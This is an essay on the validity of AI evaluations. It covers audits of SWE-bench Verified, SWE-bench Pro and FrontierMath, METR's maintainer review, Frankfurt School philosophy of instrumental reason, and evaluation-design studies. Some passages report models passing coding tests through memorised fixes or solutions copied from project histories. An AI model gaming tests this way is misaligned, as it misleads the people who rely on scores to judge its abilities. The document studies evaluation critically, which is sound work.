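SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real software. Each task comes from a problem that programmers reported and later solved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it cannot see. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and keep the 500 best, which became SWE-bench Verified.

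In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required details the task never mentioned. For example, one task's hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the task had not asked for. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every task outside the audit is sound. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

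OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, could reproduce the fix for one task from the task's identification number alone. This makes the faulty tests worse, because a model that remembers the original fix may know to name the function `get_annotation`, while a model that only understands the problem has to guess.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher put the figure at 27.4%, and human engineers put it at 34.1%. The engineers also more often identified lax tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as a task's main problem (9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents). The best models had passed 80.3%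 of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory.

Others had noticed problems too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

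The third case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, the figure rose to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that on 12 June Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version but their ranking stayed similar. So the errors mattered little for identifying the best model, but they would have badly misled anyone who took the scores as the limit of what AI could do.

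These audits were thorough, and OpenAI published findings that reflected badly on its own earlier advice. But in every case the auditors checked whether the scores were right for the benchmark's existing purpose. After both of its audits, OpenAI asked for better tests of the same ability. Epoch kept its aim and corrected the problems. The auditors' concerns also shaped the search. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that its model often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that were too strict but not ones that were too lax.

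Epoch came closest to a change of aim in September, with a new benchmark. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved as of August. A model must prove or disprove each one in a form that a program can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts outside the benchmark's rules, some with larger budgets.

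FrontierMath Erdős tests whether a model can produce new mathematics, while the older FrontierMath tests whether it can find answers that mathematicians already have. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the benchmark's 68 problems for their difficulty and significance, and Epoch calls this choice highly subjective. Epoch wanted to make more systematic a measure that people were already using informally, after AI systems began to solve Erdős problems. It does not present the new benchmark as a response to the errors in the old one.

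### The evaluation trap

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that repairs of this kind cannot fix the real problem. In his view, the designers' choices amount to a theory of the ability being tested, and if nobody examines that theory, evaluation cannot detect the limits the theory imposes.

Kalaitzidis starts from what he calls the transferability assumption, the belief that doing well on a benchmark is evidence of the broader ability. Researchers who accept it favour the systems that score well, which is the path dependence that Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li described. Kalaitzidis adds that researchers also come to understand the ability in terms of the benchmark, a loop he calls circularity. The benchmark then no longer measures something independent of itself.

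This goes further than Goodhart's law, which describes cases such as developers training models to pass software tests until the pass rate no longer tracks good engineering. There, the standard for good engineering hasn't changed, so someone who can recognise it can show how far the pass rate has drifted. In Kalaitzidis's case, people have begun to mean "passes the tests" when they say "good engineering", so nobody is looking for the gap, even though it still exists.

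To escape the trap, he proposes an audit in four steps:

1. State the ability that somebody claims for a system.
2. Identify the theory of that ability on which the claim relies.
3. Work out what the theory requires of the system and its environment.
4. Check whether the proposed test can tell a system that meets these requirements from one that gets the same score in another way.

Kalaitzidis applies the audit to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. They argue that current AI systems learn almost nothing after release, and they want systems that keep learning on their own (step 1). Their design has one part that learns from observation, one that learns from action and one that switches between the two. They draw on cybernetics, among other traditions, where learning means continually correcting errors using feedback from the environment (step 2). A system that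 learns in this sense needs a working feedback loop while it is in use (step 3). But the proposed tests measure how many attempts the system needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language. A system without the loop might pass both (step 4). Kalaitzidis suggests interrupting the feedback to see whether learning suffers.

This is a good experiment and a feasible one, but nobody has carried out the audit yet. The audit also relies on a strict standard. Under step 4, a test fails if any system without the right mechanism can pass it, which would rule out most tests of behaviour. Salaudeen and colleagues would point out that whether this matters depends on the claim the test is meant to support. A family that wants a robot to learn its way around the house has little reason to care whether it learns by feedback in the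 cybernetic sense. The mechanism matters when someone wants to predict how the robot will behave in untested conditions.

Kalaitzidis accepts a version of this point. He says researchers should give up the method if its criteria cannot separate systems that have the mechanism from systems that imitate it, or do so no better than standard benchmarks. A critic could show this by finding that standard benchmarks predict behaviour in truly new conditions at least as well as the method does. Kalaitzidis deserves credit for naming a result that would count against him. However, he also says that if two auditors derive different requirements from the same claim, their disagreement is a finding and not a defect, which makes it harder for the method to fail.

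The 2026 audits count against a strong reading of his thesis, that people who work within a framework cannot see its limits. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, yet found that improvements on it no longer reflected real gains in software development. Desai and colleagues showed, using only benchmark scores and ordinary statistics, that BBQ's accuracy score has more to do with reasoning than with bias. AI models did much of the checking in two of the three audits of broken tests, so even the systems under test can help find a test's faults.

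A weaker reading fits the audits better. In each case, the auditors found faults by comparing the tasks with something they already accepted, such as a correct proof or a competent engineer's view of a fix. They did not ask whether fixing isolated problems is the part of software development most worth measuring. The audits don't show whether the auditors were unable to question that aim or were satisfied with it and had no reason to change it.

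Kalaitzidis's own method would not settle this question either. Its four steps begin with an ability that somebody has claimed, and he says they need no outside moral or political standards. They can show that a test does not fit the claim, but not that the claim is about the wrong ability. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried more broadly about whether any inquiry built for prediction and control can question its own goals.

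### Checking a benchmark against the world

A more direct way to test a benchmark is to compare its results with the judgments of people who would have to use or maintain the work. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified. In an open-source project, maintainers decide whether to add each proposed change to the main version of the code. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them who or what wrote each one.

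Maintainers do not always agree with their own project's past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted, and they approved 68% of these. METR used this figure as the baseline, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automatic tests. Some rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the code or did not solve the problem.

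This result points the opposite way from OpenAI's audit, which found that the tests were failing correct solutions. METR also had maintainers review a few changes that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected change for only one of 27 problems. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI asked whether a correct solution could fail, while METR asked whether the solutions models had actually submitted were correct. A badly designed test does no harm until someone submits a correct solution that it rejects. METR's sample was also very small, and OpenAI had picked the tasks that gave its model the most trouble.

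METR does not claim that models can't write acceptable code. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises after getting comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. The maintainers were also reviewing old problems without their usual automatic checks. So the study is good evidence that a score of 60% did not mean a model could resolve 60% of real problems unaided, but weak evidence about how useful today's models are.

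Studies of this kind can show that a benchmark has the wrong aim, as well as that it measures its aim badly, because they measure an outcome that the benchmark's designers did not choose to score. But they are not common. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of benchmark papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, and that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

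An outside criterion can also change under the influence of what it is supposed to check. METR notes that open-source projects may adopt different standards as AI agents write and review more of their code. If maintainers got used to how models write code, approval rates would rise even if the models stayed the same. This would be a real example of Kalaitzidis's circularity, and it would be hard to distinguish from progress unless someone kept applying the old standard.

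A maintainer's approval is only one possible criterion. In 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A company that wants to save its programmers' time should therefore measure their time, while a project whose main concern is security might count the faults that turn up a year later. The two could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

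## Can measurement built for prediction and control question its own goals?

A company can measure whether an AI model saves its programmers' time, but it is harder to see how any measurement could show that saving time is the right goal. Philosophers argued about this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. Many of the best-known arguments come from the Frankfurt School, a loose group of German philosophers and social theorists that formed around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt in the 1930s.

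Suppose a town council judges its schools by the average score of their eleven-year-olds on a yearly mathematics test. Its researchers can predict next year's scores and know which teaching methods raise them. In this example, the dispute is over whether research of this kind could also show that the council should stop trying to raise the scores.

### Reason about means and reason about ends

In *Eclipse of Reason*, Max Horkheimer (1947) distinguished two ideas of reason. "Subjective reason" is the ability to classify, infer and deduce, and so find the right means to a given end. People who use it ask whether a procedure suits its purpose and take the purpose more or less for granted. "Objective reason" is the older idea, held by Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists, that reason exists in the world as well as in people's minds. On this view, everything, including human aims, belongs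 to a single order, and a life is reasonable to the extent that it fits that order. A follower of Plato could therefore call the council's goal unreasonable in itself, while someone with only subjective reason could call it unreasonable only as a means to another goal.

Horkheimer argued that subjective reason can therefore compare two aims only if both serve a third. The council can compare mathematics lessons with music lessons as preparation for a job, but if people want both for their own sake, subjective reason cannot determine which is better. Horkheimer describes the average modern intellectual as someone who accepts science as the only authority, so the claim that justice is better than injustice sounds as empty to him as the claim that red is more beautiful than blue. Horkheimer thought this was politically dangerous because, if reason cannot judge ends, the statement that dictatorship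 is bad is valid only for those who do not profit from it.

Ten years earlier, Horkheimer had drawn a related contrast between "traditional" and "critical" social theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), he objected that traditional theory takes the existing social order as given and overlooks its own place in that order. Critical theory examines the conditions it came from and tries to help people change them. Horkheimer did not reject empirical research, but he would object that the council's researchers never ask why the town has a ranking or how their own work helps keep it going.

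In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer grants that the concepts behind the older idea of reason sound mythological today, and that subjective thinking helped dissolve superstition. This leaves a gap in his case, because science's inability to verify that justice is better than injustice does not show that anything else can verify it. A reader who does not believe in Plato's order of things needs another account of how people can reason about ends.

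### Habermas's three interests

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who took over Horkheimer's chair in Frankfurt in 1964, tried to provide such an account in *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968). He argued that each kind of inquiry rests on a "knowledge-constitutive interest", a deep-seated human concern that shapes what the inquiry can study and how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* stresses that the term does not refer to a researcher's motives. A palaeontologist may not want to control anything, but her science still belongs with physics because it treats its objects as following predictable regularities.

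The technical interest is the interest in predicting and controlling the environment. It underlies the natural sciences and the social sciences that look for testable general explanations. The council's researchers do this kind of work when they vary the hours of teaching and record the scores.

The practical interest is in understanding oneself and other people. "Practical" here has an old philosophical sense, concerning how people conduct their lives together. This interest underlies the interpretive disciplines, which study cultures and meanings. Asking parents and teachers in the town what they mean by a good education is interpretive work.

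The emancipatory interest is the interest in overcoming dogma, compulsion and domination, including forms that people have not noticed. Habermas's models for this kind of inquiry were Freudian psychoanalysis and a version of Marxist social theory. In the town, someone pursuing it might ask why everyone accepts the ranking as the natural measure of a school, and find that the top-ranked schools have spent years promoting it.

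Emancipatory inquiry works through what Habermas called self-reflection. Ottmann (1982) points out in *Cognitive interests and self-reflection* that the term covers two different activities. The first comes from Kant and examines the conditions that make a kind of knowledge possible. A researcher does this when she realises that her methods can record only what pupils write on a test paper. The second exposes particular illusions, as when a patient in analysis recognises an unconscious motive and becomes able to resist it. Parents do this when they realise that they care about the scores mainly because the ranking affects the price of their house.

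According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Habermas conflated the two, but the difference matters for the council. The researcher has found a limit of all test-based research, which is no particular reason to doubt this council's goal. The parents have learned where this particular goal came from, but that does not settle whether it is a bad one.

Habermas thought technical research causes trouble only when people turn questions about how to live together into technical questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* contrasts him with Herbert Marcuse, another member of the Frankfurt School, who held that domination is inherent in the technical reason of science. Habermas criticised two ways of turning such questions into technical ones. "Decisionism" treats values as brute preferences, so leaders can only choose among them or add them up. In "technocracy", leaders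 treat goals such as growth or security as necessities and ask experts how best to reach them, so nobody debates what kind of growth people want, or why. The council would be technocratic if it announced that schools must raise standards, defined standards as test scores, and then consulted only statisticians.

### The argument in steps

Horkheimer and Habermas did not set out their shared argument as a list of steps, but a fair reconstruction is:

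1. Technical inquiry admits as evidence only what bears on successful prediction and control.
2. Such evidence does not settle whether a goal is worth pursuing.
3. So technical inquiry cannot justify its own goals by its own standards.

The claim in step 1 is close to a definition. Habermas relied on a model of science that already faced serious objections when he wrote, so actual sciences may accept more as evidence than he thought. But if the council's researchers start to count parents' considered views about the purpose of education as evidence for or against the goal, they have gone beyond what he meant by technical inquiry.

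The argument depends mainly on step 2. Suppose the researchers establish that an extra hour of drill each day raises the average score by five points but replaces the schools' music lessons, and suppose they also know what the pupils will earn at thirty. Two councillors could accept all this and still disagree about the drill, because one of them thinks a happy childhood matters whatever it leads to. More evidence of the same kind would not narrow their disagreement.

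However, "does not settle" can mean two things. The weaker reading is that technical evidence alone can never show that a goal is worth pursuing. This is hard to deny, and the conclusion requires nothing more. It is also less damaging than it sounds, since probably no method can justify its most basic standards without relying on them. The stronger reading is that technical evidence has no bearing on a goal's worth, so researchers must accept whatever goal they are given. Horkheimer comes close to this when he writes that, on the subjective view of reason, thinking cannot help at all to determine whether a goal is desirable in itself. The replies from Dewey and Blau address this stronger reading.

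People on opposite sides of the dispute can accept step 2. Horkheimer quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought ethical judgements can't be true in the way factual ones can. Anyone who agrees with Russell, and who thinks reasoning consists only of finding means to ends, will conclude that people can't reason about goals. Habermas believed that they can, and concluded that reason includes more than technical inquiry. The dispute is therefore about whether there is another way to reason about goals, and what it would look like.

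### Goals that are means to something else

The simplest reply is that many goals are also means to something else. The council presumably wants high scores because it expects pupils who score well to cope better with mathematics later, or to find better jobs. Its researchers can test this by following the pupils for ten years. If those whose scores rose through drill do no better at fifteen than similar pupils who had no drill, technical inquiry has given the council a good reason to abandon its goal.

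Horkheimer already conceded this when he allowed that people can compare aims that serve a higher one. The concession is larger than he suggested, because most everyday political disagreements about goals are partly about how well those goals serve a higher one. But this reply leaves open whether the higher goal is worth pursuing. *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (Raz, 2005) discusses arguments that people have reason to pursue the means to their ends only if the ends are worth pursuing. If that is right, proof that drill leads to better-paid jobs gives the council no reason to drill pupils unless better-paid jobs are worth having. The same question arises about whatever the jobs are for.

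### Dewey on revising ends

John Dewey, an American pragmatist, denied that this chain needs a fixed end point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that he separated prizing, which is caring for something or being drawn to it, from appraising, which is judging whether one should. An appraisal works like a scientific hypothesis. It predicts that an action will have certain consequences and that people will value them, and people test it by acting on it and seeing what happens.

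Dewey answered the standard objection that such tests cover only means by arguing that people do not fully know what their end is until they know what reaching it involves. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch, and the only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end. She has bad balance, so she decides that the lake is not so attractive after all. Similarly, the councillors pictured better teaching when they adopted their goal, but a year later they might find that higher scores have meant drill, anxious children and no music. They could then look for a less harmful way to raise the scores, or conclude that high scores are not worth so much. Organisational theorists call the second response double-loop learning.

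Dewey also denied that people bring fixed weights to such a choice. The councillors may have no definite view of how much music matters compared with mathematics until they see a timetable without music. The weights that suited last year's choice may not suit this one.

Dewey thought people's conduct is better evidence of their ends than what they say. He wrote, in a passage quoted by the commentator McDonald, that the value people attach to an end shows in the care they give to the means. A council that praises mathematical understanding but pays only for test practice reveals a good deal about its goal, and anyone can check the spending in its accounts.

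Marcuse reviewed Dewey's *Theory of Valuation* (1939) and objected that its tests do not go beyond the desires people happen to have. Dewey called desires reasonable if people form them with due regard to the risks and resources of their situation. By that standard, Marcuse wrote, the desires that produced fascism might be "frightfully reasonable". Dewey had anticipated this problem and thought that people who learned that their values arose from a small group's interest in keeping its privileges would surely revise them. Marcuse answered that fascism satisfied desires far beyond the ruling group, including the desire for strong protection and the enjoyment of power over a helpless enemy. People with such desires could learn where their values came from and still keep them. Marcuse concluded that Dewey's confidence presupposes that freedom is better than its opposite, which no test had established.

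Marcuse is right that knowing the consequences does not force anyone to give up a goal. If parents at the top schools learn that the ranking began as a way to protect those schools' funding, they may be delighted with it. Dewey himself granted that appraisal eventually reaches "the brute act of holding something dear as its limit", but he added that people can later appraise what they now hold dear, so none of it is permanently beyond question. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for a fixed end point.

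Dewey's approach is weaker on the question of whose experience counts. He wanted people to revise their values in response to the widest consequences for everyone. A council that cares only about its best pupils could run the experiment, like the results for those pupils, and carry on. Dewey can say the council judged badly only if it must consider the consequences for everyone, which is a moral requirement.

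### Blau on having several ends

In *Defending Instrumental Rationality against Critical Theorists*, Blau (2021) argues that the Frankfurt School's critique of instrumental rationality is overstated. He uses the term to mean, roughly, the ability to choose good means to ends. He thinks critics often define it too narrowly or attack the wrong target, for example by blaming it for faults that belong to capitalism. He also argues that instrumental rationality can help people pick ends, and that people almost always have several ends, one of which may rule out immoral means to another (a "side-constraint").

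Suppose a class of five scores 40, 50, 70, 80 and 80, an average of 64. If the teacher asks the weakest pupil to stay at home on the day of the test, the average rises to 70. This is an easy and effective way to raise the score, but councillors who also want every child to learn have a reason to forbid it, and they can see that reason without appealing to Plato's order of things. Instrumental reasoning can also narrow the choice of goals. If the schools can reach an average of 70 while keeping music but can reach 75 only by dropping it, a council that cares about both scores and music has a reason to consider 70 as its target.

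Blau's point about several ends corrects the picture of a calculating person with one fixed purpose. Leist (2008), who is sympathetic to pragmatism, similarly complains that Horkheimer's generation did not see the possibilities in instrumental rationality. But a side-constraint limits only people who already have the end it serves. A council that wanted only a high average would have no instrumental reason to let the weakest pupil sit the test. And where two ends conflict, the researchers can work out by how many points the music lessons lower scores, but the councillors still have to decide whether to accept that loss.

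### What measurement can show about a goal

Measurement can still show a good deal about a goal. Suppose the council tries a year of drill in a school with 100 pupils, of whom 30 are well below the pass mark, 40 are close to it and 30 are well above it. The teachers concentrate on the pupils close to the mark, who gain 10 points each. Those well below lose 5 points each because nobody has time for them, and those above stay the same. The school's average rises by (40 × 10 − 30 × 5)/100 = 2.5 points. These figures are invented, but schools could collect similar real ones.

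| Question about the goal | What the researchers can measure | What the councillors still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is it feasible? | How far drill raises the average, and for how long | Whether a gain of that size is worth the effort |
| Does it conflict with other goals? | How many music lessons each extra point costs | How many lessons a point is worth |
| Does it have side effects? | Changes in anxiety, absence and staff turnover | Which side effects no score could justify |
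| Who gains and who loses? | Gains of 10 points near the pass mark, losses of 5 well below it | Whether gains for some pupils can make up for losses among the weakest |

Some goals can be ruled out just by asking whether they are feasible. A council that wanted every school to score above the town's average could work out with arithmetic that this is impossible.

The figures on gains and losses may matter more, because the average conceals them. If the councillors adopted their goal to help struggling pupils, they now know that pursuing it has hurt those pupils. This gives them a strong reason to change the goal, which the average would not have revealed. But the reason is strong only for people who care about those pupils. Councillors who wanted more children to pass might look at the same figures and consider the year a success.

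Values also affect what the researchers find, because the researchers have to decide which side effects to look for. They will measure anxiety only if someone has thought it might matter. If the people who suffer from the drill have no influence on the research, the losses may never appear in the figures.

### Arguing about norms

Habermas replies that the judgements in the right-hand column can be argued about rationally, because a community of inquirers already relies on argument about norms. Suppose two of the council's researchers disagree about whether to publish an average that leaves out absent pupils. One says this would mislead parents, since schools could improve their figures by keeping weak pupils away. She is appealing to a norm about what researchers owe their readers, and she expects her colleague to accept it or give a reason against it. Neither treats the question as a matter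 of taste. Inquiry also needs other norms, such as reporting results honestly and answering objections. If the researchers say that only predictions can be rational and that norms are mere preferences, they deny something their own work depends on.

In his later work, Habermas tried to state the norms that people presuppose when they communicate and inquire. Marcuse's review of Dewey contains a similar thought, that scientific truth rests on free consent and has recognition rather than compulsion as its standard.

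A defender of instrumental reason could answer that norms of honesty are only means to accurate predictions. That may be partly true, but the researchers then share the goal of accurate prediction and would have to defend it against a councillor who preferred flattering results. The rejoinder works well against the view that nobody can argue rationally about norms. It helps the council much less, because two people who agree that nobody should falsify the scores may still disagree about what children should learn.

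Habermas came to see problems in his earlier account of emancipation. Critics pointed out that psychoanalysis was a poor model for it, because the analyst and the patient are not equals. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) he turned to communicative rationality, which concerns how people reach an understanding by giving each other reasons, as opposed to getting what they want by the most efficient means. On this approach, pupils, parents and teachers, rather than the philosopher, have to test any criticism of the council's goal, in a discussion where they treat each other as equals.

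The new account allows for measurement. Habermas wanted philosophers to work with social scientists, and he accepted that his own claims about rationality could be wrong. People discussing the test would need to know that the weakest pupils lost five points. They would then have to give each other reasons for accepting or rejecting that loss, and might change their minds as they listened.

Real discussions rarely live up to Habermas's ideal of open, equal debate. He first described it in a history of eighteenth-century salons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry says it was probably never fully realised even there. A public meeting about the test would attract the parents with the most time and confidence, and any agreement might only reflect who came. *Rethinking the Critique of Instrumental Reason* (2006) argues that Habermas's later theory gave up too much by weakening the idea of instrumental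 reason as a tool for criticising social injustice.

### Honneth on who questions a norm

In *Is there an emancipatory interest?* (2017), Axel Honneth returns to Habermas's idea of an emancipatory interest and blames the psychoanalytic model for the failure of Habermas's attempt to establish one. Habermas compared humanity to a patient in analysis, who struggles with himself, and so pictured it as a single subject that frees itself from its own illusions. Honneth objects that in real societies, groups struggle with one another and do not all want the same things brought to light. He notes that Habermas acknowledged some of these mistakes but never tried again to establish an emancipatory interest.

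Honneth's own account starts from the norms that hold a society together. A norm such as "every child deserves a fair chance" does not specify exactly whom it applies to or how, so any interpretation of it may be one-sided. People who benefit from the usual interpretation have little reason to question it and tend to regard it as natural. People who lose by it have an interest in learning that the norm allows other interpretations and in finding out whose interests keep the present one in place. Honneth calls this emancipatory knowledge. His examples of groups that reinterpreted an accepted norm in their own favour include the American civil rights movement and the British suffragettes.

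In the town, the council might call its test fair because every child gets the same paper and the same time. Parents whose children are still learning English could reply that a fair chance means a paper their children can read. They would also want to know which schools receive more money because of the present test, and the council's researchers could help them find out. On Honneth's account, these parents may well question the goal before the researchers do, because they have more to gain.

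Honneth admits that he has no conclusive proof that disadvantaged groups behave like this in every society. He relies on a few well-studied, fairly recent cases and on the argument that such groups have few other options. He also thinks that a group can dispel the suspicion that its own demand is partisan by exposing the interests behind the dominant interpretation. But the parents have interests too. The top schools' profits from the present test help to explain why they defend it, but do not prove that it is unfair. To show that, the parents need the kind of argument Habermas described, with reasons that people on the other side could accept.

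Measurements can be part of that argument. If the children score 20 points higher on a translated paper, the council has learned that its test partly measures English, which is a validity problem. The townspeople still have to debate whether the town should pay for translations and what it should cut to afford them.

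## How can the aims of an evaluation be revised in practice?

People who agree that a goal is open to argument still need a method for reconsidering it. Evaluators of schools and public programmes have worked on such methods since the 1960s, and AI researchers are now trying similar ones. Most of these methods revise the criteria for a good result, and only some revise the purpose behind the criteria.

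### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The management theorist Chris Argyris used a thermostat to explain two kinds of learning. A thermostat set to 20°C measures a room's temperature and turns on the heating when the room is colder. Argyris called this single-loop learning, because the measurement changes the action but not the goal. In double-loop learning, people also question the goal. A thermostat can't do this, but the people in the house can ask why they heat a room to 20°C when nobody uses it during the day.

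Suppose a hospital introduces a chatbot for booking appointments and judges it by the share of enquiries that never reach staff. Rewriting the chatbot's instructions to raise that share from 60% to 70% is single-loop learning, and so is counting the enquiries more accurately. Double-loop learning starts when someone asks whether it is good that a patient never reaches staff, since some of those patients may have given up.

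*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis on AI evaluation, adds a third loop. Johnson compares much of today's training to a thermostat. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's outputs and training steers the model towards higher ratings, but the developers have already chosen the target. A second level includes the raters, who bring their own norms and cultural habits. The third level adds the institutions and power structures around the model and the raters. In the hospital, this would mean asking why managers chose the target without consulting patients, and whether the hospital's funding rewards them for cutting staff time.

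The third loop is useful because managers who rethink a goal on their own may replace it with another that suits them just as well. But it raises questions more than it provides a procedure. Someone can always ask who chose the people who chose the goal, so the hospital has to stop asking at some point to get on with booking appointments.

### Evaluating without the stated goals

In 1972, the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed a more practical method, goal-free evaluation. The evaluator avoids learning what a programme is supposed to achieve, records all the effects she can find, and compares them with the needs of the people affected. Scriven worried that evaluators who know the goals look for the intended results and treat everything else as a side effect.

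A goal-free evaluator of the chatbot would not know that the hospital wants fewer enquiries to reach staff. She might follow 200 patients for a month and find that most of them book faster than before, but that some older patients give up and go to the emergency department. The hospital's own measure counts even the patients who give up as successes.

Critics objected that the evaluator brings in her own standards without stating them. Like the town council's researchers, she has to choose which effects to look for, and a doctor might choose differently from an accountant. The hospital's goal may be bad, but everyone can read it. Scriven answered that people's needs replace the goals as the standard. This helps, but deciding what people need, rather than merely want, also takes a value judgement. Goal-free evaluation is therefore better at finding unplanned effects than at deciding how much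 they matter.

The World Values Benchmark in Johnson's thesis has a similar difficulty, because it has no pass mark and no right answers. It gives a language model questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer with how often people in different countries chose it. Johnson tested two versions of PaLM, a Google model from 2022. PaLM's answers on belief in hell and on abortion were closest to those of Americans, but its answers to ten questions combined were close to those of people in Spain and Luxembourg. Johnson wants policymakers and affected communities to use such profiles to decide whether a model's values suit a particular use.

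The profile still depends on the evaluator's choices. With one wording per question, the smaller PaLM scored 0.29 on an axis from traditional to secular values. It scored 0.59 when Johnson averaged over several wordings, and 0.78 when she also corrected for the model's general tendency to choose answers such as "very important". She had good reasons for both corrections, because tiny changes in wording had produced unstable results. But a policymaker who sees only the final map would not know how much the corrections changed the model's position.

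In 1969, Scriven also coined the word meta-evaluation for the evaluation of evaluations. Daniel Stufflebeam, another American evaluation theorist, developed the idea into checklists and chaired the committee that published standards for educational evaluation in 1981. The standards cover whether an evaluation is useful, feasible, ethical and accurate. A meta-evaluator could therefore find the hospital's figures correct and still fault the evaluation because the figures don't help anyone make a better decision. Stufflebeam also wanted evaluators to study people's needs before a programme starts, so they could judge whether its goals address those needs.

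### Criteria drift

Criteria can also change without anyone planning it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several checks, each either a short program or an instruction to a judge model, while the developer marks some outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the check that best matches these marks, and reports what share of the bad outputs the checks catch and what share of the good ones they wrongly fail.

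Nine practitioners who had built software on language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The researchers had given GPT-3.5 a set of 100 tweets and told it to list up to three well-known entities from each, with a one-sentence description, and not to extract hashtags as entities. The participants had to produce a set of checks for these lists.

The nine participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns. One of these two also twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent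 with earlier grades.

The participants also disagreed about what their criterion against hashtags meant. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted Nike left off the list, while another wanted it listed without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, a program that looked for the "#" character, which suited only the second. Further grading would not have helped the first participant, because all the candidate checks were based on the same interpretation of the criterion.

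Which reading is right depends on what the list is for. A company counting mentions of Nike needs the name even if it came from a hashtag. Someone testing whether the model follows instructions exactly might want it left out. Drift in the criteria can therefore show that nobody has settled the aim, but neither the tool nor the grading can settle it.

Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria without human help. On product descriptions for an online shop, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs with four checks, and SPADE caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, both caught only 33% of the bad summaries, but EvalGen needed three checks and SPADE five. This suggests that having a person choose the criteria helps. However, the researchers both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs, so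 their criteria were likely to match their grades.

They doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs in front of them. They compare this with courts, where judges keep refining a standard as new cases arrive. The comparison is reasonable, but nine people working for 40 minutes cannot show what would happen after a month. It is also unclear whether the drift improved the criteria. The two participants who moved from "all" to "most" may have realised that their first rule was too strict for any real use, or they may have lowered their standards to what GPT-3.5 could manage.

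### Learning or overfitting?

For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from such professionals. Each participant read three requests to a chatbot, such as one for advice on losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good reply. Then they read three replies from different models and added or revised criteria. Five language models did the same exercise.

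Before seeing any replies, the dietitians used their training to write criteria, such as recommending only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users more often asked for plain language, a clear layout and food they could afford. The language models' criteria mostly restated the request.

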